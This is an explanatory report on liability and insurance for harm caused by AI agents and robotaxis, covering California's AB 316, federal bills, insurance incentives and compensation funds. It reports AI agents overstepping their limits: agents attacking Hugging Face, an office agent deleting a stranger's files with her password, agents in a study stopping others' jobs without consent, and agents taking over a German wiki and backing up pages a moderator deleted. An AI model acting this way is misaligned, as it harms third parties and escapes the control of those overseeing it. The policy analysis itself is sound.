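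If either suit succeeds, OpenAI will have a stronger reason to contain its agents, but neither suit includes a claim for Hugging Face's losses. Citigroup's fines in Britain also did not compensate those harmed.

Other pending cases concern harm that a person, rather than an AI agent, did to third parties. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. That claim depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn about a user, so it will not settle who is liable for what an agent does by itself.

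### What California's AB 316 changes

California law would now bar Air Canada's argument. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, they may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for the bill from the state's labour federation, and opposition from the state's chamber of commerce and the industry group TechNet.

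Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, had in mind chatbots that had coaxed children into harming themselves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the bill's wording covers strangers as well as users, and LASST relies on it against OpenAI. In August, Fortune (2026) described the law as unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company. OpenAI can no longer avoid liability in a California civil case by arguing that they do not.

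The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted." The statute creates no new right to sue, so the architect would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame each other. The management firm could argue nobody would expect an office agent to log in to a former tenant's account. The application builder could argue the firm gave the agent too much access. Both could argue the architect should not have emailed a password or gone without a backup.

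The argument about foreseeability matters most. A firm can almost never foresee the particular sequence of steps that led to the harm, so a court that requires this would in effect restore the defence that AB 316 abolished. But a firm could plainly foresee that an agent with deletion rights might delete the wrong thing, and Yao notes that some scholars favour this more general test. California's attorney general argues similarly in the Hugging Face case, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models.

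Blaming someone else would help the defendants less in California than it helped Tesla in Florida. California limits each defendant to its own share only for losses such as pain and distress. For financial losses, a victim can usually collect the full amount from any liable defendant. The architect would need only one solvent defendant to recover those losses, and that defendant would have to seek the others' shares from them.

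### Employee, product or contractor

An employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Some lawyers would apply the same rule to AI agents. The architect would then compare the agent with a careful human assistant, who would not log in to a stranger's account and delete her files. The management firm would therefore have to pay, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

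The idea has a precedent in Roman slave law. Mukherjee and Chang explain that enslaved people had no legal personality, but that some managed a fund for their master and traded with outsiders. If the master had ordered a transaction, the other party could claim the whole debt from him. Otherwise, it could claim only up to the value of the fund. A modern legislature could require an operator to set aside money before giving an agent access to the internet, though a cap on liability would leave third parties to bear any losses above it.

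Employer liability has an exception that works badly for AI agents. An employer doesn't have to pay when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic, but the victim can still sue the employee. If an AI agent strays that far from its instructions, the victim has nobody to sue unless the law makes someone else liable.

Yao argues that the developer should pay. Under his proposal, a court would use the log of the agent's actions to determine how the harmful step related to the user's goal. If the agent had abandoned that goal, the developer would be strictly liable for designing a system that could do so without checking with the user. If the agent was still pursuing the goal but by means the user had not approved, the court would treat it like an independent contractor, whose client is usually not responsible for how the work is done. The loss would then tend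 to fall on whichever company gave the agent its powers without suitable limits. A user who had knowingly approved the risky step or waived the safeguards would bear part of the loss.

To avoid liability, a developer would have to make its agents ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how reliable their advice is, check periodically that the agents are still doing what the user wants, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If a record was missing, a court could assume the facts least favorable to whoever was supposed to keep it.

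This puts pressure on the companies that can fix the problem, and a judge can more easily see whether a confirmation step exists than whether a neural network is safe. But it suits a dispute between a user and a developer better than a claim by a stranger. The architect would have to wait while two companies argued about a log she had never seen. If a judge cleared the management firm based on the log and the application builder was a start-up with no money, she would get nothing. She would do better if each company were liable to her for the full loss and they used Yao's test afterwards to divide it between them, much as a British car insurer pays first and then seeks reimbursement.

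Product liability reaches the developer more directly, but the architect would have to prove a defect. Mukherjee and Chang propose another way to establish fault. They would treat an agent's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of the choices of the people behind it, then trace how those choices led to the harm. That could help a court divide responsibility among many companies. But it still depends on fault, so it would do little for a stranger harmed by an agent that everyone had handled with care. The employee rule comes closer to covering that case, because it depends only on whether the agent's own conduct fell short.

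### The federal bills

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about what the product does. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the architect would not have to persuade a court that her files were property, though she would still have to prove that something was wrong with the product. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, which would make it easier for a customer to pass a loss back to the developer.

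The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the system and its limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. The professional's clients would be most affected, though they could still sue the professional. This arrangement is tolerable if the professional has good insurance and can check the AI's work, but it is harder to defend when an agent takes hundreds of steps while the professional is doing something else.

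Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Agents that nobody can identify

All these rules assume that the victim knows whose agent caused the harm. In May 2026, agents began using DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). A moderator started deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backups. Outside researchers didn't work out where the agents had probably come from until late August.

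Their evidence was indirect. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI already knew. OpenAI said it couldn't respond to a report it had not seen.

This would probably be enough to start a lawsuit, and a court could then order OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over their records. In the United States, a victim can even sue an unnamed defendant and use the court's powers to identify it. But the moderator had mainly lost time, and no lawyer would take that case for a share of the damages.

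Lawmakers could require agents to carry an identifying tag, as India does for orders placed by trading algorithms. A tag would help with accidents like these, but it would do little against an operator who could remove it to stay hidden. When losses are small, a public authority that can collect penalties is more likely to act than the victims are.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. If the management firm's agent had used such a model, connected to the mailbox by free software that volunteers had written, the model's licence would almost certainly have disclaimed all liability. The disclaimer would not bind the architect, but she might find that the developer was in another country, that the volunteers had no money, and that an unknown person had altered the model before the firm downloaded it.

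AB 316 covers people who modify an AI system, so someone who removed a safeguard could not argue in defense that the model acted autonomously. This helps the injured person only if she can find whoever removed it. The operator is usually the only party she can pursue, and if the operator is an individual with few assets, she will probably bear the loss herself. Requiring operators to carry insurance would help when they comply, though some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their liability policies.

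Making the original developer pay for all the harm others do with its model would probably end the practice of publishing models. That would also hurt the many people who use them harmlessly, often because they are cheap or can be run without sending private data to another company. It makes more sense to hold developers liable only for releasing a model without testing it for foreseeable dangers. After publication, the developer can't watch how people use the model, correct it on their machines or take it back, so nearly all of the care it can take comes before release. This narrower liability would not compensate people harmed by a model that had passed reasonable tests.

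### Agents with different owners

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so it made no difference to the victim which agent did what. Deciding who should pay is harder when agents belonging to different people interact. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied such interactions in *Worse Together*, with simulations where several people needed the same limited resource.

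The study tested up to five recent models on 77 constructed scenarios in four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times for each arrangement. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. In a third, each person had their own agent, but the agents could not send messages. The table compares the first two arrangements for Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models in the study.

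| What people shared | How the researchers measured success | Separate agents | One agent for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
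| A group order or booking | One person's specific request honoured | About half the single agent's rate | About twice the separate agents' rate |

Some of the failures had an obvious culprit. In the computing setting, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. A person whose job was stopped could reasonably blame the owner of the agent that stopped it. But runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than other runs of the same scenario, so the owner could reply that the agent had used a scarce resource sensibly.

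Other failures had no culprit. As the groups grew from four people to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Work that could have fit the budget never got done. Tort law seldom makes anyone pay for failing to help a stranger, so none of the owners would be liable.

The group orders often went wrong because of timing. Somebody had nearly always told the ordering agent about the special request, but only 47 to 67 percent of requests had reached the agent's working memory before it placed the order. Some of those requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with Opus 5, 45.5 percent succeeded without any changes, and 73.1 percent succeeded when the ordering platform rejected orders until the agent had read its messages.

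Fairly simple changes also helped in the other settings. In the clinic, giving every agent clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3 percent, higher than the single agent's. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse than a single agent, but somebody has to write the common rules and get every owner's agent to follow them.

The study has limits as evidence about liability. The researchers designed the scenarios to create competition, and they used AI models to judge whether an agent had obtained consent, without checking those judgments against human ones. Everyone who lost out was part of the group, so the results don't show how often interacting agents will harm outsiders. But they do suggest that the platform could have prevented some of the harm in the group orders at the lowest cost. It had supplied neither the models nor the agents, so rules aimed at developers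 and operators would not cover it.

When several owners split a loss, each may have too little at stake to pay for preventing it. Suppose eight owners' agents together cause an $80,000 loss on a shared platform, and a $20,000 safeguard would have prevented it. If each owner bears an eighth of the loss, each would save only $10,000 by buying the safeguard, so none of them will buy it alone, whereas a platform that had to bear the whole $80,000 would.

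## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

A liability insurer loses money when its customers hurt people, so it has a reason to make them careful. But customers have less to lose from an accident once they are insured, which gives them less reason to be careful. Scholars disagree about which effect is usually stronger. If insurers have little influence, requiring robotaxi companies or AI agents' operators to buy insurance would help compensate injured bystanders but wouldn't prevent many accidents.

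Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers do much of a regulator's work by judging which safety measures are worthwhile and monitoring whether customers adopt them. After selling a policy, an insurer gains from every accident it prevents. Lower risks also let it cut premiums and win business.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they point to competition as one reason insurers do too little. Suppose an insurer spends $600,000 teaching a fleet to avoid accidents, and this saves $500,000 a year in claims. The insurer must keep that customer for more than a year to recover its money. But at the first renewal, a rival that didn't pay for the training can offer the now safer fleet a lower premium.

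### The insurer's tools

Trout collects the methods insurers use, drawing largely on Ben-Shahar and Logue. The most direct is to charge riskier customers more. An experience-rated premium rises after a customer has accidents, but an insurer can also inspect the customer's precautions beforehand and set the price accordingly. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect the power plants it covers and adjusts each premium based on the results.

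Monitoring can change behaviour too. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them more closely, in exchange for a possible discount, became 30 percent safer. Those drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less.

A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer bears. Abraham and Schwarcz object that a deductible is simply less insurance, so any care it produces isn't the insurer's achievement. They are right, though a policy with a deductible may still be better than one without. It matters to an injured bystander whether the insurer advances the deductible, because if the customer must pay it first and goes bankrupt, the bystander may never receive that money.

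Insurers can make cover conditional on a precaution, or refuse to cover a firm at all. Refusal works only if the firm needs insurance to operate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of oil shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for Iranian oil in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped transporting Iranian oil. Websites do not require proof of insurance from an AI agent, so its operator can ignore an insurer's refusal.

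Refusing to pay a claim after an accident is a worse way to protect bystanders. The threat of refusal may discourage recklessness, but if the insurer does refuse and the firm has no money, the victim gets nothing. Britain's rules for self-driving cars avoid this by making the insurer pay the victim, even when it can then recover the money from a careless owner.

Insurers can pay for safety research. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Airbags protect people inside the car, many of them the insurers' own customers, but the institute now also rates how well cars brake for pedestrians.

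### When cover reduces harm

Trout's framework starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. Buying cover weakens the firm's incentive to take care (moral hazard), so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to strengthen that incentive outweigh this effect. If the firm would already take the right amount of care without insurance, the insurer has no shortfall to correct.

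In the earlier robotaxi example, a strictly liable developer can cut its expected harm to bystanders from $1 million a year to $500,000 by spending $300,000 on precautions. The table shows the expected harm for two developers with different assets.

| Developer's assets | No insurance | Full cover, same premium for everyone | Full cover, premium based on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
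| $8 million | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

Insurance prevents accidents in only one of the four insured cases, where the developer was too poor to pay the full damages on its own and its insurer can see whether it takes care. When the insurer charges everyone the same premium, insurance doubles the harm from the richer developer's fleet, even though the victims are paid in full.

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large losses that fall on strangers. Strangers can't take their business elsewhere, and young companies tend to neglect dangers that have not yet caused harm. Insurers also try harder when more of their own money is at stake. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. One large policy is also cheaper to supervise than a thousand small ones.

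Research on pollution fits this pattern. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes increased harm, while insurance against catastrophic spills appears to have reduced it. Insurers do worse with harm that takes decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, because by then the firm that should pay a higher premium may no longer exist. Car and drone accidents usually cause immediate injuries, which makes them easier to insure in this respect.

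A dominant insurer keeps more of the benefit of its own safety research than an insurer with many rivals who can copy the results. But if customers are liable only for negligence, and courts judge them by common industry practice, a dominant insurer may want common practice to stay undemanding. It would still help the worst firms catch up, but it would have less reason to pay for research that raised the standard for everyone. Strict liability removes that conflict, which is why Trout favours it.

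Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. Trout did the research before joining and without AIUC's funding, but the finding that specialist insurers can make AI safer still suits the company's business. The most important part of the finding does not depend on Trout's word, since Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

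### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a useful test case for insuring AI agents, because both involve complicated software that outsiders find hard to inspect. The market grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen. Victims sued, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, because officials hoped insurers would spread good security practices faster than government could.

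Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurers did not make the companies they covered more secure. Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires and sometimes required specific controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. An applicant could truthfully report using it but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing on its premium.

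An insurer that did better inspections would have lost customers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe pressure on insurers from clients and brokers to keep assessments light. They also report that insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. In these attacks, criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

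Trout blames the surge largely on the COVID-19 pandemic, which pushed employees into hurried remote work. That can't explain why claims rose in 2019. Trout also points out that insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, has since returned to its earlier level. This shows that cyber insurance is profitable, but not that it makes anyone safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims. If claims double and the insurer triples its premiums, its loss ratio falls from 60 to 40 percent even though its customers suffer twice as much harm.

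There is better evidence that insurers' methods have improved. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, partly through cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers have also largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. These steps address the weaknesses of the questionnaire. Researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without these measures to know how many attacks they prevent.

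Insurers have also made it harder to learn from attacks. After a breach, an insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. A report of the company's mistakes could help people harmed by the breach prove negligence, so the lawyers sometimes keep the findings out of the record. Trout adds that they sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing findings even with the company that was attacked, which may then leave the weakness in place. The insurer may also have no record of which safeguards had been working, so it can't tell which ones to require of other customers.

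Both sides of the debate want laws that force companies to disclose more about incidents. Strict liability would also help, because victims would no longer need a company's incident report to prove carelessness, so its lawyers would have less reason to suppress it. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should rely mainly on direct regulation, such as compulsory audits and testing. They acknowledge that regulators would also struggle to judge which safeguards work. Unlike insurers, though, regulators don't lose business by asking too many questions.

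### Cover for AI agents in 2026

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies instead of inspecting it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions that took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, these exclusions let an insurer remove coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a general liability policy, the basic cover most businesses buy.

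More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. One proposed wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an injured person who only suspected that AI was involved could give the insurer grounds not to pay by saying so in the lawsuit. But some insurers only want the option of excluding AI claims. AIG, for example, obtained approval for an exclusion and said it had no current plans to use it.

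An insurance exclusion for AI harm gives a solvent firm a good reason to control its AI, because the firm will pay for any harm itself. It gives no such reason to a firm with few assets, and that firm's victims lose their best source of payment. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the AI.

The architect whose files an office agent deleted would be less affected, because insurers had already removed many losses of electronic data from general liability policies. She would need the management firm to have cyber or professional liability cover. Even a cyber policy might not pay, because the agent used a valid password. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) points out that an agent can cause a large loss without any security breach.

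Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. CFC added explicit AI wording to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, which protects the business using the model more than the strangers it might harm.

A $25 million policy would easily cover the architect's $200,000 loss. But that limit is well below the $100 million at which insurers start to give a policy special attention, according to Trout. To influence customers with small policies, an insurer needs a cheap way to check on them.

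AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Outside auditors and technical testers check agents against it. Insurers could use the standard instead of designing a new inspection for each customer. It would help the architect only if the testers checked whether an agent would use a stranger's password, and if the customer kept the safe settings afterwards. AIUC also sells insurance, so it profits from certifying more agents, but it has a reason to be strict to the extent that it bears the cost of claims when certified agents fail.

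Zhu suggests basing premiums on how much an agent may do without approval. A tool that drafts emails for an employee to send would cost less to insure than one that can delete files or make payments, even if both used the same model. An insurer can check an agent's permissions much more easily than predict its behaviour. Premiums based on permissions would have given the management firm a direct reason to remove its office agent's permission to delete files.

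### How insurers price robotaxis

Crashes are easier to insure than most mistakes by AI agents, because crashes are visible and insurers have decades of data on what injuries cost. Even Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to be able to model them reasonably well. In September 2026 Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners for its European robotaxis, starting in Germany. The partnership covers fleet insurance, general and product liability, claims handling and safety research (Browning 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). Because Waymo runs its own software, it can improve its safety record, and a premium tied to that record would reward it for doing so.

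The insurer Lemonade charges Tesla owners about 50 percent less per mile while Full Self-Driving is on, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). The discount encourages drivers to use the system, which helps Tesla sell it. To reward Tesla for improving the system, Lemonade would have to change the discount as each software version proved safer or more dangerous. Lemonade may also be offering the discount partly to attract customers.

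Other insurers want more evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found lower crash rates in Waymo's data, but the data came only from limited deployments. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that an insurers' trade association wants reliable data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

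Chance explains some of this caution. In the earlier example, a fleet seriously injured five people a year on average, and a cheap software change would have reduced that to three. If the injuries occur independently, the fleet will injure three people or fewer in about one year out of four even without the change. An insurer that cut the premium after one good year would often be rewarding luck. With ten times the mileage, the averages would be 50 and 30, and the fleet without the change would injure 30 or fewer in less than 1 percent of years. Experience rating therefore rewards safety much more clearly in a large fleet than in a small one.

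Minor collisions are more common than serious ones, so insurers can learn from them faster. But a car that rarely scrapes its bumper may still be bad at detecting a child between parked cars. For a new fleet, an insurer would probably learn more from testing the software in advance than from the first year of claims.

American states also require different amounts of cover. PYMNTS counts 38 states with liability insurance rules for autonomous vehicles, and their minimums range from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. If the developer in the robotaxi example had no other assets, even California's minimum would pay only half of the $10 million injury.

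### When every customer runs the same model

Insurers can promise large payments for small premiums because their customers usually don't all have accidents at once. AI makes simultaneous losses more likely, because a fault in one model could affect thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers.

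Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a stranger a $1 million loss. In the first case, the losses are independent. In the second, all the customers run the same model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of developing a fault that makes them all cause a loss that year. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that keeping extra money available costs the insurer 5 percent of that money a year.

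| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a very bad year | About $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per customer that covers both | About $10,500 | About $59,500 |

If losses were independent, claims would exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the shared fault occurred, an insurer that had kept only $20 million in reserve could pay each victim 2 cents on the dollar. Its finances would look healthy until then, because it would face no claims in 99 years out of 100.

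Real portfolios lie between these extremes because customers use a model in different ways, so one fault wouldn't affect them all. But the example explains why insurers limit their AI policies even when average losses look manageable. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

The liability caps in businesses' contracts with a model's developer would usually stop their insurers from recovering much from the developer. An insurer can still put pressure on the developer by charging more to cover businesses that use a less reliable model. That works only if the businesses can switch to another provider and the insurer can tell which model is safer.

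### Proposals to build an insurance market for agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. An AIUC employee led the work, with contributors from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics told Rosanes that AIUC gains commercially if businesses buy specialist cover. But Trout and colleagues identify a real problem. Most insurers already cover AI agents without having decided to, through what the paper calls "silent" cover, in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Rosanes reports their estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents is silent.

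Silent cover helps victims while it lasts, because the policy may pay. It does little for safety, because an insurer that hasn't asked about a customer's autonomous agents can't reward the customer for controlling them. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

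Trout and colleagues divide the work of replacing silent cover into eight parts: incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards, policy wording, customer assessment, pricing, monitoring, and claims handling. Insurers would pool their incident records, and governments would require companies to report severe incidents. The industry would also fund a research body like the one for road safety. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, is a precedent.

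A shared database would help every insurer, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let the others contribute. Some authority would have to require contributions, or insurers would have to deny access to those that didn't share. Insurers would also need common definitions. If one recorded the architect's loss as a cyberattack and another as an employee's mistake, they couldn't tell from their combined records how often agents misuse passwords.

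Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test each agent and set prices using its score, because past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months. Insurers did estimate nuclear risks with very little accident data. Trout says that by the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. But reactors changed much more slowly than AI agents do, so a test score would stay useful only if the insurer repeated the test whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions changed.

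The proposal also recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. This would address the secrecy that held back cyber insurance. But as long as victims must prove negligence, the report could help them do so and increase the insurer's payout. Lawmakers would need to require the report, or make the operator strictly liable so that the report mattered less in court.

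Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude correlated risks that they currently can't insure, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model. This would keep insurers solvent but leave some bystanders unprotected. The policy could pay a stranger harmed by the operator's own mistake, but a stranger harmed by a fault in the model would have to collect from the operator or win a case against the developer.

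### Insurers owned by their customers

In a mutual insurer, the customers own the company and receive any surplus. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes a separate mutual pool for each industry that uses AI agents. The pools would be modeled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs, through which shipowners have insured one another's liabilities since 1855. Members pay contributions during the year, and a club can demand more if claims are higher than expected. Clubs also inspect ships and can turn away owners who run them badly.

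Suppose three robotaxi developers form a mutual and share all their losses equally. Each faces the same choice as before, whether to spend $300,000 on precautions that prevent $500,000 of expected harm. A developer that did so alone would receive only a third of the benefit, about $167,000, so it would not take the precautions. If none of them does, each pays $1 million a year in shared losses. If all three do, each pays $300,000 for precautions and $500,000 in losses, a total of $800,000. All three would therefore vote to make the precautions compulsory.

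The rule works only if the mutual can check that members follow it, since each would save $133,000 a year by cheating. Shipowners can send a surveyor to inspect a hull. AI developers and robotaxi companies would not want rivals inspecting their software, but the mutual could employ its own engineers and forbid them to pass on what they learned. It would also need the power to expel members or raise their contributions, which competition law may restrict. Trout says American law already exempts insurers from much federal antitrust law, but doesn't let a mutual arbitrarily exclude an AI company.

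Shipping also shows that a mutual can protect its members better than it protects their victims. Clubs traditionally reimbursed a shipowner only after the owner had paid the claim. In *The Fanti* (1990), Britain's House of Lords enforced this condition against cargo owners whose shipowner was insolvent, so they could not collect from the club. British law has since removed the condition for death and injury claims, and treaties let victims of oil tanker spills claim directly from the insurer. An AI mutual would need to let victims claim directly from the start, and it should cover financial losses too, because agents mostly cause losses of that kind.

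Mutual ownership does not make losses independent. If a pool's members are hospitals that all use the same model, one fault could produce claims against every member, and each would have to help cover the others' losses as well as its own. A pool that covered several industries and models would spread the risk better, but its members would know less about one another's work. Either kind of pool would need its own insurance for the largest losses, from companies that worry about the same shared fault.

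## When does a compensation fund weaken the incentive for safety?

A compensation fund can pay a person injured by an autonomous car even if the car had no defect and nobody was careless. Its effect on safety depends mainly on how it raises its money. If every developer pays the same levy, most of them gain little by preventing accidents. If each pays for the accidents its own cars cause, the fund can encourage safety more than lawsuits do.

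### What a levy rewards

Suppose two robotaxi developers run fleets of the same size. One spends $300,000 a year on the precautions in the earlier example, and the other spends nothing. A fund compensates everyone they injure, at an average cost of $1.5 million a year. It can charge both developers the same flat levy, or charge each an experience-rated levy based on its own record.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
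|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $300,000 | $0 |
| Expected harm to bystanders | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total cost with a flat levy | $1,050,000 | $750,000 |
| Total cost with an experience-rated levy | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under the flat levy, the careful developer pays $250,000 a year towards injuries its rival causes. If it dropped its precautions, both levies would rise to $1 million, but it would still save $50,000 overall. With ten fleets of equal size, it would save $250,000, because the other nine would pay most of the cost of its extra accidents.

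A flat levy weakens the incentive for safety less when one company dominates the market. If the fund adjusts the levy each year to match its payouts, a developer that does 70 percent of the driving pays for 70 percent of its own accidents. That share is above the 60 percent threshold in the robotaxi example, so the developer would take the precautions, but a small newcomer would not.

A fund with a flat levy could also restore the incentive through recourse, by paying the victim and then suing any developer whose carelessness caused the injury. As with British insurers, this would encourage precautions if the fund recovered more than 30 percent of what it paid for a careless developer's accidents. A national fund would be better placed to recover that much than a dozen competing insurers, because it would handle the claims for every injury that a software fault had caused.

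Lawmakers must also decide whether victims may refuse the fund's offer and sue. Victims with large losses and good evidence will often sue, which keeps some pressure on developers to improve safety but makes their costs harder to predict. A cap on what the fund pays leaves part of the loss with the victim. If the levy is experience-rated, meaning that it depends on a developer's past claims, the cap also removes that part of the loss from the developer's bill.

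### A flat tax on vaccines

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains, people who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first file a petition against the government. Court officers called special masters decide these petitions. A petitioner may reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the law generally bars damages for unavoidable side effects.

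An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the injection they must appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other petitioners must show a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings without an overall cap. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress set those amounts in 1986, and American prices have roughly tripled since.

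The money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the health agency that helps run the programme. The tax does not depend on how often a vaccine leads to a claim. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about 3.1 for every million doses of flu vaccine and 0.36 for every million doses of hepatitis A vaccine (HRSA, *Data & Statistics*, 2026), although both vaccines carry the same tax. Manufacturers may not be able to prevent all of the extra flu claims, since the table includes shoulder injuries caused by how the injection was given. But a manufacturer that made its flu vaccine safer would still pay the same tax per dose.

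A weaker incentive for safety matters less for vaccines than it would for robotaxis, because regulators review the evidence on each vaccine before anyone can sell it. A flat levy on driving software would need a similarly demanding regulator.

The programme has also become slow, with petitions taking two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting at the end of September 2025. The average petition is still faster than the Key Largo crash case, in which the victims waited six years for a verdict.

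*Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) shows that the programme compensated about 85 percent of petitioners whose cases ended between June 2024 and November 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year it paid petitioners $143 million and spent another $64 million on legal fees and costs, including those of some petitioners who lost. That is 45 cents for each dollar paid to petitioners, not counting the cost of the government's own lawyers and the special masters. Shavell's estimates for ordinary lawsuits were a dollar or more per dollar paid to victims.

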